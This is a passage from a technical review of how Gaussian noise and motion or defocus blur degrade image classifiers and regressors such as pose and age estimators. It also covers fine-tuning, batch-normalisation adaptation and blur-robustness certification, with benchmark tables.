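| DeiT-S, ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 16.1% (Gaussian) | 37.3% (motion) |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST, severity 4 (Preble and colleagues) | 59% (Gaussian) | 30% (motion) |

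Noise is worse in five of the six rows, but this count overstates the harm from noise because two of these rows show only the highest severity. On the ImageNet-C scale, noise grows much faster than motion blur from one level to the next. DeiT-S was less accurate under motion blur at severities 1 to 3, but less accurate under noise by severity 5. AgroVisNet's accuracy losses under noise similarly accelerated between severities 2 and 3. Benchmarks that report only the highest severity therefore tend to make noise look worse than those that report mild levels.

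At severities 1 to 3, motion blur reduced DeiT-S's accuracy more than Gaussian noise did, even though measurements by Becker and colleagues show that the blur changed the pixels less. Their measurements also show that motion blur at severity 4 and Gaussian noise at severity 2 have nearly equal PSNR and nearly equal LPIPS. DeiT-S was less accurate under motion blur than under noise when both were at severity 2. Unless its accuracy rose as the blur got stronger, it was also less accurate under motion blur at severity 4 than under noise at severity 2. Motion blur was therefore more harmful to this network at nearly equal distortion, as the averaging argument predicts. This inference relies on distortions measured on COCO photographs, which may differ somewhat from those on ImageNet.

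The equal-length comparison on CIFAR-10-C gave the opposite result. Noise reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy by three times as many percentage points as motion blur did. The lengths in that comparison correspond to RMS changes of about 0.07, somewhat smaller than the 0.11 of the matched pair.

Image size could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a network averages each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 picture to produce a 32 × 32 picture. This reduces independent noise from an RMS of 0.11 to about 0.016, but a blur much longer than seven pixels is still clearly visible. A network for large photographs can therefore suppress much of the noise and keep enough detail to recognise many objects. If the original picture were only 32 × 32 pixels, the same averaging would leave almost nothing to recognise.

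The two networks also differ in architecture and training data. DeiT-S is a transformer, ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and they were trained on different images. Image size doesn't explain every case either. Fashion-MNIST images are only 28 × 28 pixels, yet motion blur was still by far the worse of the two corruptions for the network that Preble and colleagues trained, although the blur may simply have been very strong for such small images.

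The effect of blur also seems to depend on how much detail a task requires. Plant diseases that discolour large parts of a leaf remain visible through moderate blur. Handwritten digits consist of broad strokes, and in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on them held up under a short motion blur but fell under a defocus blur that spread each stroke over a wider area. Telling apart photographs of many similar classes requires more detail, and a 15-pixel blur nearly halved VGGNet-16's accuracy on Caltech-256.

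Results for image-text models are also mixed. Blur did the most damage in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, but noise did more damage than weakened detail in the size-matched test by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues.

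## What training on corrupted images and adaptation recover

Most of the networks in the benchmark comparisons had trained on clean photographs. After further training on blurred pictures, VGG-16 regained most of the accuracy it had lost to defocus, so erased detail explained little of that loss. Retraining can test other corruptions and tasks in the same way, but the resulting accuracy is only a lower limit on the accuracy the pictures allow, because training can fail for other reasons. In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2021) apply similar reasoning to detecting objects from moving cameras. They explore five classes of remedy, each aimed at different possible causes of the gap in detection performance between sharp and blurred images.

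### Fine-tuning on blur

*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* shows that shrinking a blurred photograph can improve VGG-16's accuracy without any retraining. Shrinking the photograph also shrinks the blur, which brings the edges closer to the sharpness of those in the training images. Under the strongest defocus blur, a disk with a radius of eight pixels, the network's five best guesses included the right class for 22.5% of photographs when the shorter side was 512 pixels and 61.0% when it was 256. For a very strong Gaussian blur, accuracy rose from 3.4% at 512 pixels to 30.2% at 128, although accuracy on sharp photographs was much lower at 128 than at the larger sizes.

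Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished network on new pictures, recovered much more. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 for three passes through the training images, using different mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. For camera shake, they generated 10,000 random curved paths and tested on separate ones. The table shows how often the right class was among the network's top five guesses.

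| Test photographs | No fine-tuning | Sharp and four strengths of defocus | Strongest defocus only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Straight horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

The network trained only on the strongest defocus recognised 16% of sharp photographs. The whole loss comes from the mismatch between training and test pictures, because a sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred copy. A mismatch alone can therefore lower accuracy more than any blur in the table did for the original network.

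Training on a mix of sharp and defocused images considerably improved accuracy on camera shake but lowered it by 2.7 points on straight motion blur. Two other mixtures, each with a single strength of defocus, lowered accuracy on straight motion blur by 2.2 and 2.7 points, so the drop is probably not an accident of one training run. The researchers point out that defocus weakens fine detail in every direction, while straight motion weakens it in only one. The network did as well as before on sharp images, so it had not just stopped using fine detail. Perhaps it learned to handle images that are sharp in every direction or blurred in every direction, but not images blurred in only one.

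Training on camera shake transferred much better, raising accuracy on straight motion blur from 83.3% to 88.5%, almost as high as on camera shake itself. A curved path blurs a picture in several directions by different amounts, and some of the 10,000 random paths were probably close to straight.

Before fine-tuning, the average entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the classes, rose from 1.18 nats on sharp photographs to 3.80 under the strongest defocus. These values correspond to about three and about 45 equally likely classes. After fine-tuning, the entropy under the same blur was 1.66 nats, or about five classes. The high entropy before fine-tuning is consistent with blur weakening the evidence for the right class, since a blur that pushed the scores firmly towards one wrong class would have produced confident mistakes.

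The researchers also looked for the layer at which the fine-tuned network corrects for blur. They recorded which features were active at each position in the sharp and blurred versions of an example photograph. After fine-tuning, the two patterns still differed strongly in the early layers but were similar by the last pooling layer. So premise 3 of the averaging argument, that averaging doesn't cancel the shifts blur causes in early units, may well be true. But later layers can learn to correct for those shifts with the same number of units, so the shifts need not affect the network's answer.

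Fine-tuning recovers less of the loss on tasks that depend on exact positions. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and the usual score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The strongest defocus lowered this score from 70.0% to 23.1%. Fine-tuning raised it to 43.0%, recovering about 40% of the loss, compared with almost 90% in classification. The researchers think blur affects segmentation more fundamentally because it smears the boundary between an object and its background.

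### Whether training on one corruption helps with another

If noise and blur harm a network through the same general weakness, training on either should help with both. Dodge and Karam (2017) tested this in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, using VGG-16 on several sets of photographs, including Caltech101 and Caltech256, which contain about 100 and 250 kinds of object. They corrupted half of the training pictures in each batch with either Gaussian noise (standard deviation up to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale) or Gaussian blur (up to 10 pixels). The scores below are areas under the curve of accuracy against corruption strength, so they cover both mild and strong corruptions.

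| Training pictures | Caltech101, noise | Caltech101, blur | Caltech256, noise | Caltech256, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Training on noise recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise but barely helped with blur, and training on blur barely helped with noise. The network trained on clean pictures did worse under blur than under noise on both collections, as expected from the averaging argument, but the ranges of blur and noise were not matched in strength. A Gaussian blur of 10 pixels leaves little more than patches of colour in a picture 224 pixels wide.

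A single network trained on both corruptions was nearly as accurate as the networks trained on just one, though somewhat worse on blur. Dodge and Karam then combined three networks, trained separately on clean, noisy and blurred pictures. Averaging their outputs gave accuracies of 0.78 for noise and 0.66 for blur on Caltech101, slightly below the single network trained on everything. Weighting the outputs differently for each picture raised these to 0.80 and 0.72. A small network set the weights from the picture alone, using fewer than 100,000 parameters, compared with 135 million in each VGG-16. The kind and strength of a corruption must therefore be easy to detect, and a network that detects a corruption can adjust for it specifically, which plain averaging cannot do.

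Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images corrupted, and repeated each run ten times. Networks trained only on clean images reached about 25% accuracy when impulse noise replaced 20% of the pixels, and about 20% under a Gaussian blur of two pixels. When 10% to 20% of the training images were corrupted in the same way as the test images, accuracy rose to about 91% under the noise and above 80% under the blur. Corrupting a larger share of the training images added little accuracy.

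The recovery under blur is surprising because a Gaussian blur of two pixels almost erases the fine detail in such small images. Most of the information needed to distinguish the ten classes must lie in coarser patterns or in very faint traces of the fine ones. Images with the strongest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, remained harder to classify than those with milder noise even after the networks were trained on them, probably because noise that strong permanently hides some of the information.

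Training with the strongest impulse noise lowered accuracy on clean images only from about 92% to 91%, even when most or all training images contained it. Training mainly on the stronger blurs lowered it far more. One likely reason is that impulse noise at this level leaves four pixels in five unchanged, so the training images still contain real fine detail, whereas a network trained only on blurred images gets no examples of sharp ones.

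Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained on, so their results don't show whether training on one corruption helps with others. Parde, Zhao and Tong tested this in *Better Models Through Worse Images* (2026), presented at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on 16 categories of ImageNet photographs, using clean pictures, blur, two kinds of noise, or snow, fog and rain. They then found the strongest blur and the strongest noise at which each network still classified pictures correctly, and compared these thresholds with those of people who watched pictures emerge gradually from extreme blur or noise.

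Training on noise greatly improved tolerance of noise and modestly improved tolerance of blur. Training on blur improved tolerance of the widest range of corruptions, including noise. This conflicts with the earlier result on Caltech101, where a network trained on blurred images did no better under noise than one trained on clean images.

The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement. A network can often tell 16 broad categories apart by their coarse shapes, and training on blur encourages it to use them. Coarse shapes also survive noise well, because a network that has learned to average over many pixels can still detect them. Caltech256 has many similar classes that coarse shapes do not separate. Dodge and Karam also left half of their training pictures clean, which encouraged their network to keep using fine detail, and noise fills a picture with false detail.

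The two studies also use different measures. A threshold depends on the strongest corruption a network can tolerate, while an area under the curve weights all corruption levels equally. Some of the gain that Parde and colleagues found might therefore be limited to strong noise.

They attribute much of the difference between their networks to how severely the training images were corrupted. Networks trained on milder noise were much less robust, about as robust as those trained on bad weather. However, training on severe noise does not always help with blur. Dodge and Karam trained on noise as strong as the worst Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and their network's score for blur on Caltech256 did not improve. The kind of blur also matters, since Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improved performance on Gaussian blur but reduced it on motion blur.

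*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports more favorable results on transfer. Training a network on clean images and then on corrupted versions of the same images improved its robustness to both seen and unseen corruptions. However, average performance over several unseen corruptions can rise even when performance on one of them falls, as it did for straight motion blur after training on defocus blur.

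### Adapting to a batch of corrupted images

Fine-tuning requires labelled pictures and some idea of which corruption to expect. Batch adaptation requires neither, and it changes only the statistics used in the batch-normalisation layers. For each batch of corrupted pictures, these layers compute every feature's mean and variance and use them in place of the values stored during training. The network's weights and the layers' learned scale γ and shift β do not change. Transformers mostly use another kind of normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for every input, so they have no stored values to replace.

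The method works best on a uniform change in brightness, which shifts a filter's whole activation map by the same amount. The mean shifts by that amount too, so subtracting the new mean removes the change everywhere except at the borders.

Suppose the edge detector with weights 1, 0 and −1 gives normally distributed responses to clean photographs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10, and that γ = 1 and β = −1. After the ReLU, the unit is active only where the response is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each response. Suppose also that a blur reduces every response to 40% of its clean value.

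| Pictures | Spread of responses | Active positions, stored statistics | Active positions, new statistics | Share of the latter also active on the clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 16% | 16% | All |
| Noisy | 0.27 | 36% | 16% | About a third |
| Blurred | 0.04 | 0.6% | 16% | All |

With the stored statistics, the unit is active in far too many places on noisy pictures and almost nowhere on blurred ones. The new statistics restore the normal level of activity in both cases. They correct the responses to blurred pictures perfectly, because blur shrank all the responses by the same factor and the layer scales them back up. On noisy pictures, two thirds of the active positions are still wrong, because rescaling shrinks the signal and the noise together and so cannot improve the ratio between them.

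In this idealised case, batch adaptation undoes the systematic change and leaves the random one, so blur should benefit more than noise. Real blur, however, weakens fine edges more than coarse ones, so no single factor restores both. If a batch contains motion blur in several directions, a detector for vertical edges may keep all of its response in some pictures and a tenth of it in others, and the shared variance will be wrong for both groups. Adaptation would work better if the camera shook in the same way for every picture. Where blur has erased a pattern, rescaling cannot restore it and only amplifies rounding errors.

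Batch adaptation can also help with noise more than we would expect from the first layer alone. A ReLU turns zero-mean noise into an upward shift, and the next normalisation layer can subtract the part of this shift that is common to all pictures and positions. Zaigrajew and colleagues recovered little accuracy by removing a common shift from a model's final representation, but batch adaptation may recover more because it corrects both the mean and the scale throughout the network.

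The method needs a varied batch. If every picture shows a cat, the fur raises the new mean of a feature that detects fur, and subtracting that mean removes evidence that the pictures show cats. The same replacement is possible in regressors with batch-normalisation layers, such as those that estimate an object's pose.

### Proving that a blur cannot change the answer

Testing a network on blurred images covers only the blurs tested. Certification, also called verification, proves that no change within a stated family alters the network's classification of a given image. It is hard to choose a family that contains realistic blurs but is small enough to check.

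An earlier method allowed any blur kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood, which gives very loose limits. For example, in an image with repeating vertical stripes of values 1, 1, 0, 0, every pixel away from the border has both a black and a white pixel in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so it may take any value from 0 to 1. The allowed images then include almost every possible picture of that size, and no useful classifier gives the same answer for all of them.

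Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, instead describe the blur with a single variable z, its strength. At z = 0 the kernel leaves the picture unchanged, at z = 1 it is a chosen blur kernel k, and in between each weight changes linearly. For a diagonal motion blur three pixels long, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and its two neighbours on the diagonal have weights of z/3. Because convolution is linear, the blurred picture is

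x + z(k∗x − x) = x + zδ.

The pictures in the family therefore lie on a straight line from the sharp picture to the fully blurred one. A new first layer computes x + zδ from z, so the extended network has one input instead of the 3,072 values of a small colour picture. Each weighted sum in the original first layer is w·x + z(w·δ), and its exact range over an interval of z is easy to compute.

Because of the ReLUs, the software can only calculate bounds on each value in the later layers. If these bounds are too wide to settle the question, it divides the interval of z into shorter pieces and checks each one. This quickly becomes precise with one variable, but with thousands of independent pixel values, halving each range just once would produce far too many pieces to check.

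The researchers tested fully connected networks on handwritten digits from MNIST and several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many images they certified for every strength of motion blur from 0 to 1.

| Pictures and direction of motion | 3 × 3 kernel | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0° (of 45) | 44 | 42 | 33 | 26 |
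| MNIST, 45° | 44 | 41 | 30 | 16 |
| MNIST, 90° | 44 | 44 | 39 | 36 |
| MNIST, 135° | 42 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 0° (of 50) | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 45° | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 90° | 42 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 135° | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

For every picture it could not certify in these tests, the software found a blur strength that made the network answer wrongly, so the counts are exact for the chosen pictures. ResNet-18 had classified all 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when they were sharp, so 42 of 50 is a share of its correct answers, not its accuracy on the whole test set. Checking all 50 for one type of blur took about one to four hours. Brückner and Lomuscio also ran the earlier method for comparison, and it certified no picture for any network, even with the smallest kernel.

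The direction of motion blur strongly affects results on digits. Part of the difference comes from the kernels, since nine pixels along a diagonal span about 1.4 times the distance of nine along a row. But results also differ between blurs of equal length, with 36 digits certified at 90° and 26 at 0°. Handwritten strokes are often upright or lean to the right. A vertical blur runs mostly along these strokes, while a 135° blur runs across them and spreads them out, which would explain why it did the most harm.

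Sharpening did much less damage than blur. With a 3 × 3 kernel at full strength, ResNet-18 kept its answer for 46 of 50 pictures under sharpening and for 32 under box blur, which averages the whole neighbourhood equally. The sharpening kernel adds to each pixel the difference between it and the mean of its four nearest neighbours, which is almost the reverse of the blur. Both changes are systematic and depend on the picture in nearly the same way, but blur removes part of the picture's pattern while sharpening strengthens it. The harm therefore depends on the direction of a systematic change as well as on its regularity.

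A certificate for one blur kernel does not cover every blur that looks weaker. At z = 0.5, the nine-pixel kernel gives an even blend of the sharp image and the fully blurred one. A camera that moves half as far produces a shorter line of equal weights. That kernel is outside the certified family and needs its own proof, as do kernels from curved camera paths. The method allows several variables, so one family could combine several kernels, but each additional variable makes the check harder.

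Certifying a classifier against noise is harder because noise has no such line. Verifiers usually let every pixel vary independently within a small range, so the problem again has thousands of variables. Gaussian noise is unbounded before clipping, so at best one can prove that a wrong answer is improbable.

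## Benchmark results for regressors

A classifier has a margin within which small shifts don't change its top class, but a regressor has none. A regressor's output is typically a weighted sum of the network's last features, ŷ = w·z + b, so a corruption that changes the features z by Δz changes the output by w·Δz. A classifier computes one weighted sum per class, and its top class stays the same if a corruption raises them all equally. A regressor that outputs one number has only one sum, so any change to that sum changes the prediction.

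### Systematic error and scatter

Suppose a parked car's camera films a bend for which the right steering angle is 10°. Under a constant blur, a network outputs 8° on every frame. Under noise, its outputs average 10° with a standard deviation of 2°. The typical (root-mean-square) error on a single frame is 2° in both cases, but averaging the outputs over many frames reduces the error only under noise. The last column shows a noise that also shifts the average output by 1°, which rectifiers can cause, and has a standard deviation of 1.73°.

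| Frames averaged | Blur | Noise, scatter only | Noise, scatter and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0° | 2.0° | 2.0° |
| 4 | 2.0° | 1.0° | 1.3° |
| 25 | 2.0° | 0.4° | 1.1° |
| 100 | 2.0° | 0.2° | 1.0° |

A classifier that only had to distinguish bends of more than 5° from straighter roads would be right on every blurred frame and on 99.4% of frames with scatter only.

Benchmarks usually report a single measure of error that combines systematic error and random scatter. Averaging the signed errors over many pictures would not reliably separate them either. In *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024), the steering network PilotNet tended to predict angles that were too small in light rain, so the car would turn less than it should. These errors have opposite signs on left and right bends and can cancel in the average, even though every bend has a systematic error. In heavy rain,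 the predictions had almost no correlation with those for clear weather, which could mean that they were widely scattered or that they were nearly the same on every road.

Blur can also introduce an error that would hardly affect a classifier. A four-pixel blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the three pixels to its left moves the whole picture 1.5 pixels to the right. A network that locates an object perfectly in the blurred picture is then 1.5 pixels off when measured against the original label.

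### Horse-C

Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019), in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, tested networks that locate body parts in pictures. An expert marked 22 points, such as the eye, the elbow and the feet, in 8,114 video frames of 30 Thoroughbred horses. The researchers shrank most frames to 288 × 162 pixels, then applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to every frame at five severities. The resulting dataset, Horse-C, contains 608,550 corrupted images.

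The error is the distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the distance from the horse's nose to its eye. The nose-to-eye distance is about 30 cm on a real horse and 19 pixels in an average frame, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to about 3 cm. The table shows the errors of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with and without batch adaptation.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
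| Gaussian noise | 0.427 | 2.187 | 5.556 | 7.843 | 8.894 |
| Gaussian noise, adapted | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.314 | 0.649 | 1.410 |
| Motion blur | 0.213 | 0.290 | 0.340 | 0.864 | 1.596 |
| Motion blur, adapted | 0.160 | 0.224 | 0.335 | 0.501 | 0.645 |
| Defocus blur | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.369 | 1.569 | 3.480 |
| Defocus blur, adapted | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.763 |

Without adaptation, the error was far higher under noise than under either type of blur. At severity 2, the error under noise was 2.187, which is about 66 cm on a real horse and 13 times the error under defocus blur. At severity 5, the average error was about 168 pixels, more than the height of the frame.

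Batch adaptation removed most of this damage, cutting the noise error at severity 2 by 91%, to 0.201. It helped less with motion blur, cutting the error by 23% at severity 2, 42% at severity 4 and 60% at severity 5. The result at severity 3 is an outlier, with the error falling only from 0.340 to 0.335. Another table by Mathis and colleagues, which seems to include horses the network had not trained on, gives a fall from 0.77 to 0.51 for the same network and blur at severity 3.

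For horses seen in training, the error on clean pictures was 0.115 without adaptation and 0.086 with it. The contrast between noise and blur is sharper after subtracting these errors. At severity 2, adaptation removed about 94% of the extra error under noise, but only 24% under defocus blur and 21% under motion blur.

### Why adaptation helps so much with noise

These results are the opposite of those calculated earlier for a single edge detector, where adaptation corrected blur perfectly but not noise. That calculation assumed that blur weakens every response by the same factor, which real blur does not do.

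Lowering the contrast comes much closer to satisfying that assumption, and adaptation almost completely corrected its effect on the horses. At severity 5, the error fell from 6.406 to 0.103, close to the error on clean pictures. Without adaptation, strong noise and low contrast caused similarly large errors, even though unclipped noise has zero mean and a loss of contrast is entirely systematic.

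Most of the damage from mild and moderate noise therefore seems to have come from a correctable change in feature statistics, such as the upward shift that rectifiers cause. The remaining random part did little harm at severity 2, which supports premise 2 of the averaging argument better than the raw errors do. The network may average out much of the random part and still fail because of the shift, which the argument does not include. But adaptation corrects the scale of the features as well as their mean, and Horse-C does not measure how the outputs vary over repeated draws of noise, so this explanation is still an inference.

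Adaptation also changes which corruption looks worse. With it, motion blur was slightly more harmful than Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 3, and noise was more harmful at severities 4 and 5. Motion blur at severity 4 and Gaussian noise at severity 2 cause nearly the same pixel error on COCO photographs. On the horse frames, adaptation reduced the error from 0.864 to 0.501 under this blur and from 2.187 to 0.201 under this noise, so blur became the more harmful of the two. The pixel errors may not match on the horse frames, because these are smaller than typical COCO photographs and a blur of the same length covers more of the animal.

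The detailed figures are for one ResNet-50, but Mathis and colleagues also report average errors for two MobileNetV2s and two EfficientNets. For all five networks, noise caused larger average errors than motion blur, with and without adaptation. The near tie at severity 3 is particular to ResNet-50. With adaptation, the smaller MobileNetV2 had an error of 1.41 under noise and 0.61 under motion blur, and EfficientNet-B0 had errors of 0.93 and 0.53.

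Part of the gap between noise and blur in this benchmark comes from pretraining. Without adaptation, starting from ImageNet weights lowered the average error under motion blur for all five networks but raised it under Gaussian noise for all five. For ResNet-50, the blur error fell from 2.29 to 1.08, while the noise error rose from 3.53 to 5.25.

These networks are only partly regressors. They produce a heatmap, a grid of scores for where a body part might be, and then add a small correction to the best position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression* that a heatmap can have several peaks of similar height. A slight change in the picture can then move the answer from one peak to another, much as a classifier switches classes. An average error of about 2 could therefore mean that every point is off by 2, or that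 a quarter of the points are off by 8 and the rest are almost right. The steering-angle example, in which every small shift changes the output, describes only the first case.

### Estimating age from corrupted faces

A network that estimates a person's age comes closer to a pure regressor. Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, trained a ResNet-50 on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and tested it on 13 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. They measured its performance with the coefficient of determination,

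R² = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a person's true age, ŷᵢ the network's estimate and ȳ the average true age. Perfect estimates give 1. Always answering ȳ gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | −2.536 | 0.159 | 0.410 | −3.906 |
| Batch adaptation | 0.510 | 0.759 | 0.727 | 0.702 |
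| Subspace alignment | 0.580 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 0.635 | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.792 |

Before adaptation, noise again raised the error far more than blur did. Batch adaptation reduced the mean squared error by 86% under Gaussian noise and by 71% under motion blur. The error was still about twice as high under noise as under motion blur, and it also remained higher under noise after fine-tuning with labels. At this severity, however, the noise also changes the pixels much more than the blur does.

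Without adaptation, the main error under strong noise was probably systematic. Impulse noise scored −2.539 and shot noise −2.522, almost the same as Gaussian noise, although the three change a picture in different ways. This would be natural if all three made the network predict nearly the same wrong age for everyone, whereas such close scores would be a coincidence if each noise scattered the estimates separately. If the network always predicts c, then R² = −(c − ȳ)²/v, where ȳ and v are the mean and variance of the true ages, so a score of −2.54 puts c about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. In a plot by Adachi and colleagues, the features of corrupted faces shrink almost to a single point, which fits this explanation.

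Many adaptation methods make a classifier's predictions more confident, but they can't be used on an ordinary regressor because it doesn't output class probabilities. Other methods match the mean and variance of every feature to those of the training data, which can fail in a regressor because many features never vary. The age network has 2,048 features, but on its training data they vary in only 76 independent directions.

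Subspace alignment, proposed by Adachi and colleagues, finds the main directions of variation in the training features and matches the means and variances along them. It gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the output, and it adjusts only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. The small number of directions also suggests that features should not be counted as independent estimates to average, although it describes how clean pictures differ, not how noise spreads through the features.

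Adachi and colleagues also tested head-pose regressors, but they changed the people's gender rather than the image quality. Batch adaptation raised the average R² only from 0.706 to 0.746, and it reduced the error on clean pictures of unfamiliar horses by only 9%. Batch adaptation evidently corrects for noise much better than for a change of subject.

### PoseBench

*PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 60 pose-estimation models under ten corruptions. In its results for people, noise and blur rank in the opposite order from Horse-C. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted pose counts as correct if its points lie close enough to the true ones, and the score is averaged over ten levels of strictness.

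Most of the models use heatmaps. SimCC treats each coordinate as a choice among many narrow classes, while Poseur and PRTR are regression-based and output the coordinates directly. The table compares four models built on the same ResNet-50 with the average of all 11 regression-based models. The scores on corrupted images are averages over five severities.

| Model | Type | Clean | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
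|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline | Heatmap | 71.8 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| SimCC | Classification | 72.1 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
| Poseur | Regression | 74.2 | 40.6 | 47.9 |
| PRTR | Regression | 67.3 | 33.7 | 40.2 |
| Average of 11 models | Regression | 73.6 | 40.7 | 48.4 |

All 11 regression-based models scored lower under motion blur than under Gaussian noise, as did every heatmap and classification model tested on the same photographs. Poseur, a regression model, kept 55% of its clean score under motion blur and 64% under noise. The heatmap model SimpleBaseline kept 55% and 65%, and the classification model SimCC kept 54% and 65%. The type of output therefore made little difference to the gap between blur and noise.

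The impulse noise results suggest that weak noise does not explain the difference from Horse-C. Ma and colleagues replaced 3% to 27% of the pixels, as in ImageNet-C, and all 11 regression-based models still scored higher under this noise than under motion blur. The horse network, by contrast, had an average error of 5.56 under impulse noise and 1.08 under motion blur. The Gaussian noise strengths cannot be matched to those of ImageNet-C because Ma and colleagues list them from 1 to 6 without stating the scale.

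The two error measures may explain some of the disagreement. In Horse-C, a point that lands eight nose-to-eye distances away adds eight times as much error as one that lands one distance away. In PoseBench, moving a point that is already far off even farther adds little error. Noise that moves some points far would therefore look worse in Horse-C, and blur that moves nearly every point slightly would look worse in PoseBench. The human models also had far more varied training data. COCO provides over 118,000 labelled training images, while each horse network trained on about 1,470 frames of ten horses.

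### Steering, driving paths and depth

Work on driving is extensive, but much of it averages results across corruptions. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) tested networks that predict steering angles from camera images. For one network trained on clean images, the mean absolute error rose from 3.35 on clean images to an average of 11.33 when they applied one corruption at a time. That average covers Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, colour changes and lens distortion, so it does not show which corruption increased the error most.

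Villarreal and colleagues then trained the network on corrupted images while a second branch learned to reconstruct the clean image from the same internal features. The error under single corruptions fell to 3.53, nearly as low as the original network's error on clean images. Training can therefore restore much of the accuracy that steering networks lose under these corruptions, as similar training can for classifiers.

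*RoCA* (2025) reports separate results for motion blur with SparseDrive-S, a model that plans a car's path. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths was 0.729 m under motion blur and 0.577 m in low light. Further training on the degraded images with correct paths reduced these distances to 0.573 m and 0.547 m. The rate of predicted collisions fell from 0.369% to 0.118% under motion blur but rose from 0.145% to 0.228% in low light, so a smaller average distance did not always mean a safer path. Low light also darkens the image, so it is not a substitute for a noise test.

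Newer tests cover more corruptions but do not group them by whether their changes average to zero. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses 41 camera corruptions. It classifies JPEG compression as noise and classifies high-pass filtering, which removes coarse patterns, as blur. An average over either group would provide little evidence for or against the averaging argument.

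Ma and colleagues cite the RoboDepth benchmark as evidence that training on high-resolution images makes depth estimation more robust. In their own tests of four heatmap models for human pose, larger inputs raised three models' average scores on corrupted images, but by less than on clean images. Higher resolution might help a network average out pixel noise, but these scores combine all the corruptions, so they don't show whether it does.

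There is much less evidence on regressors than on classifiers. The direct comparisons of noise with blur come from one set of horse videos, one age network and 11 regression-based models of human pose, and none of them matches the two corruptions in size or measures systematic error and scatter separately. Separating the two errors would require many noisy copies of each picture. The shift caused by noise would be the network's average output over those copies minus its output on the clean picture, and the scatter would be the spread of its outputs over the copies.
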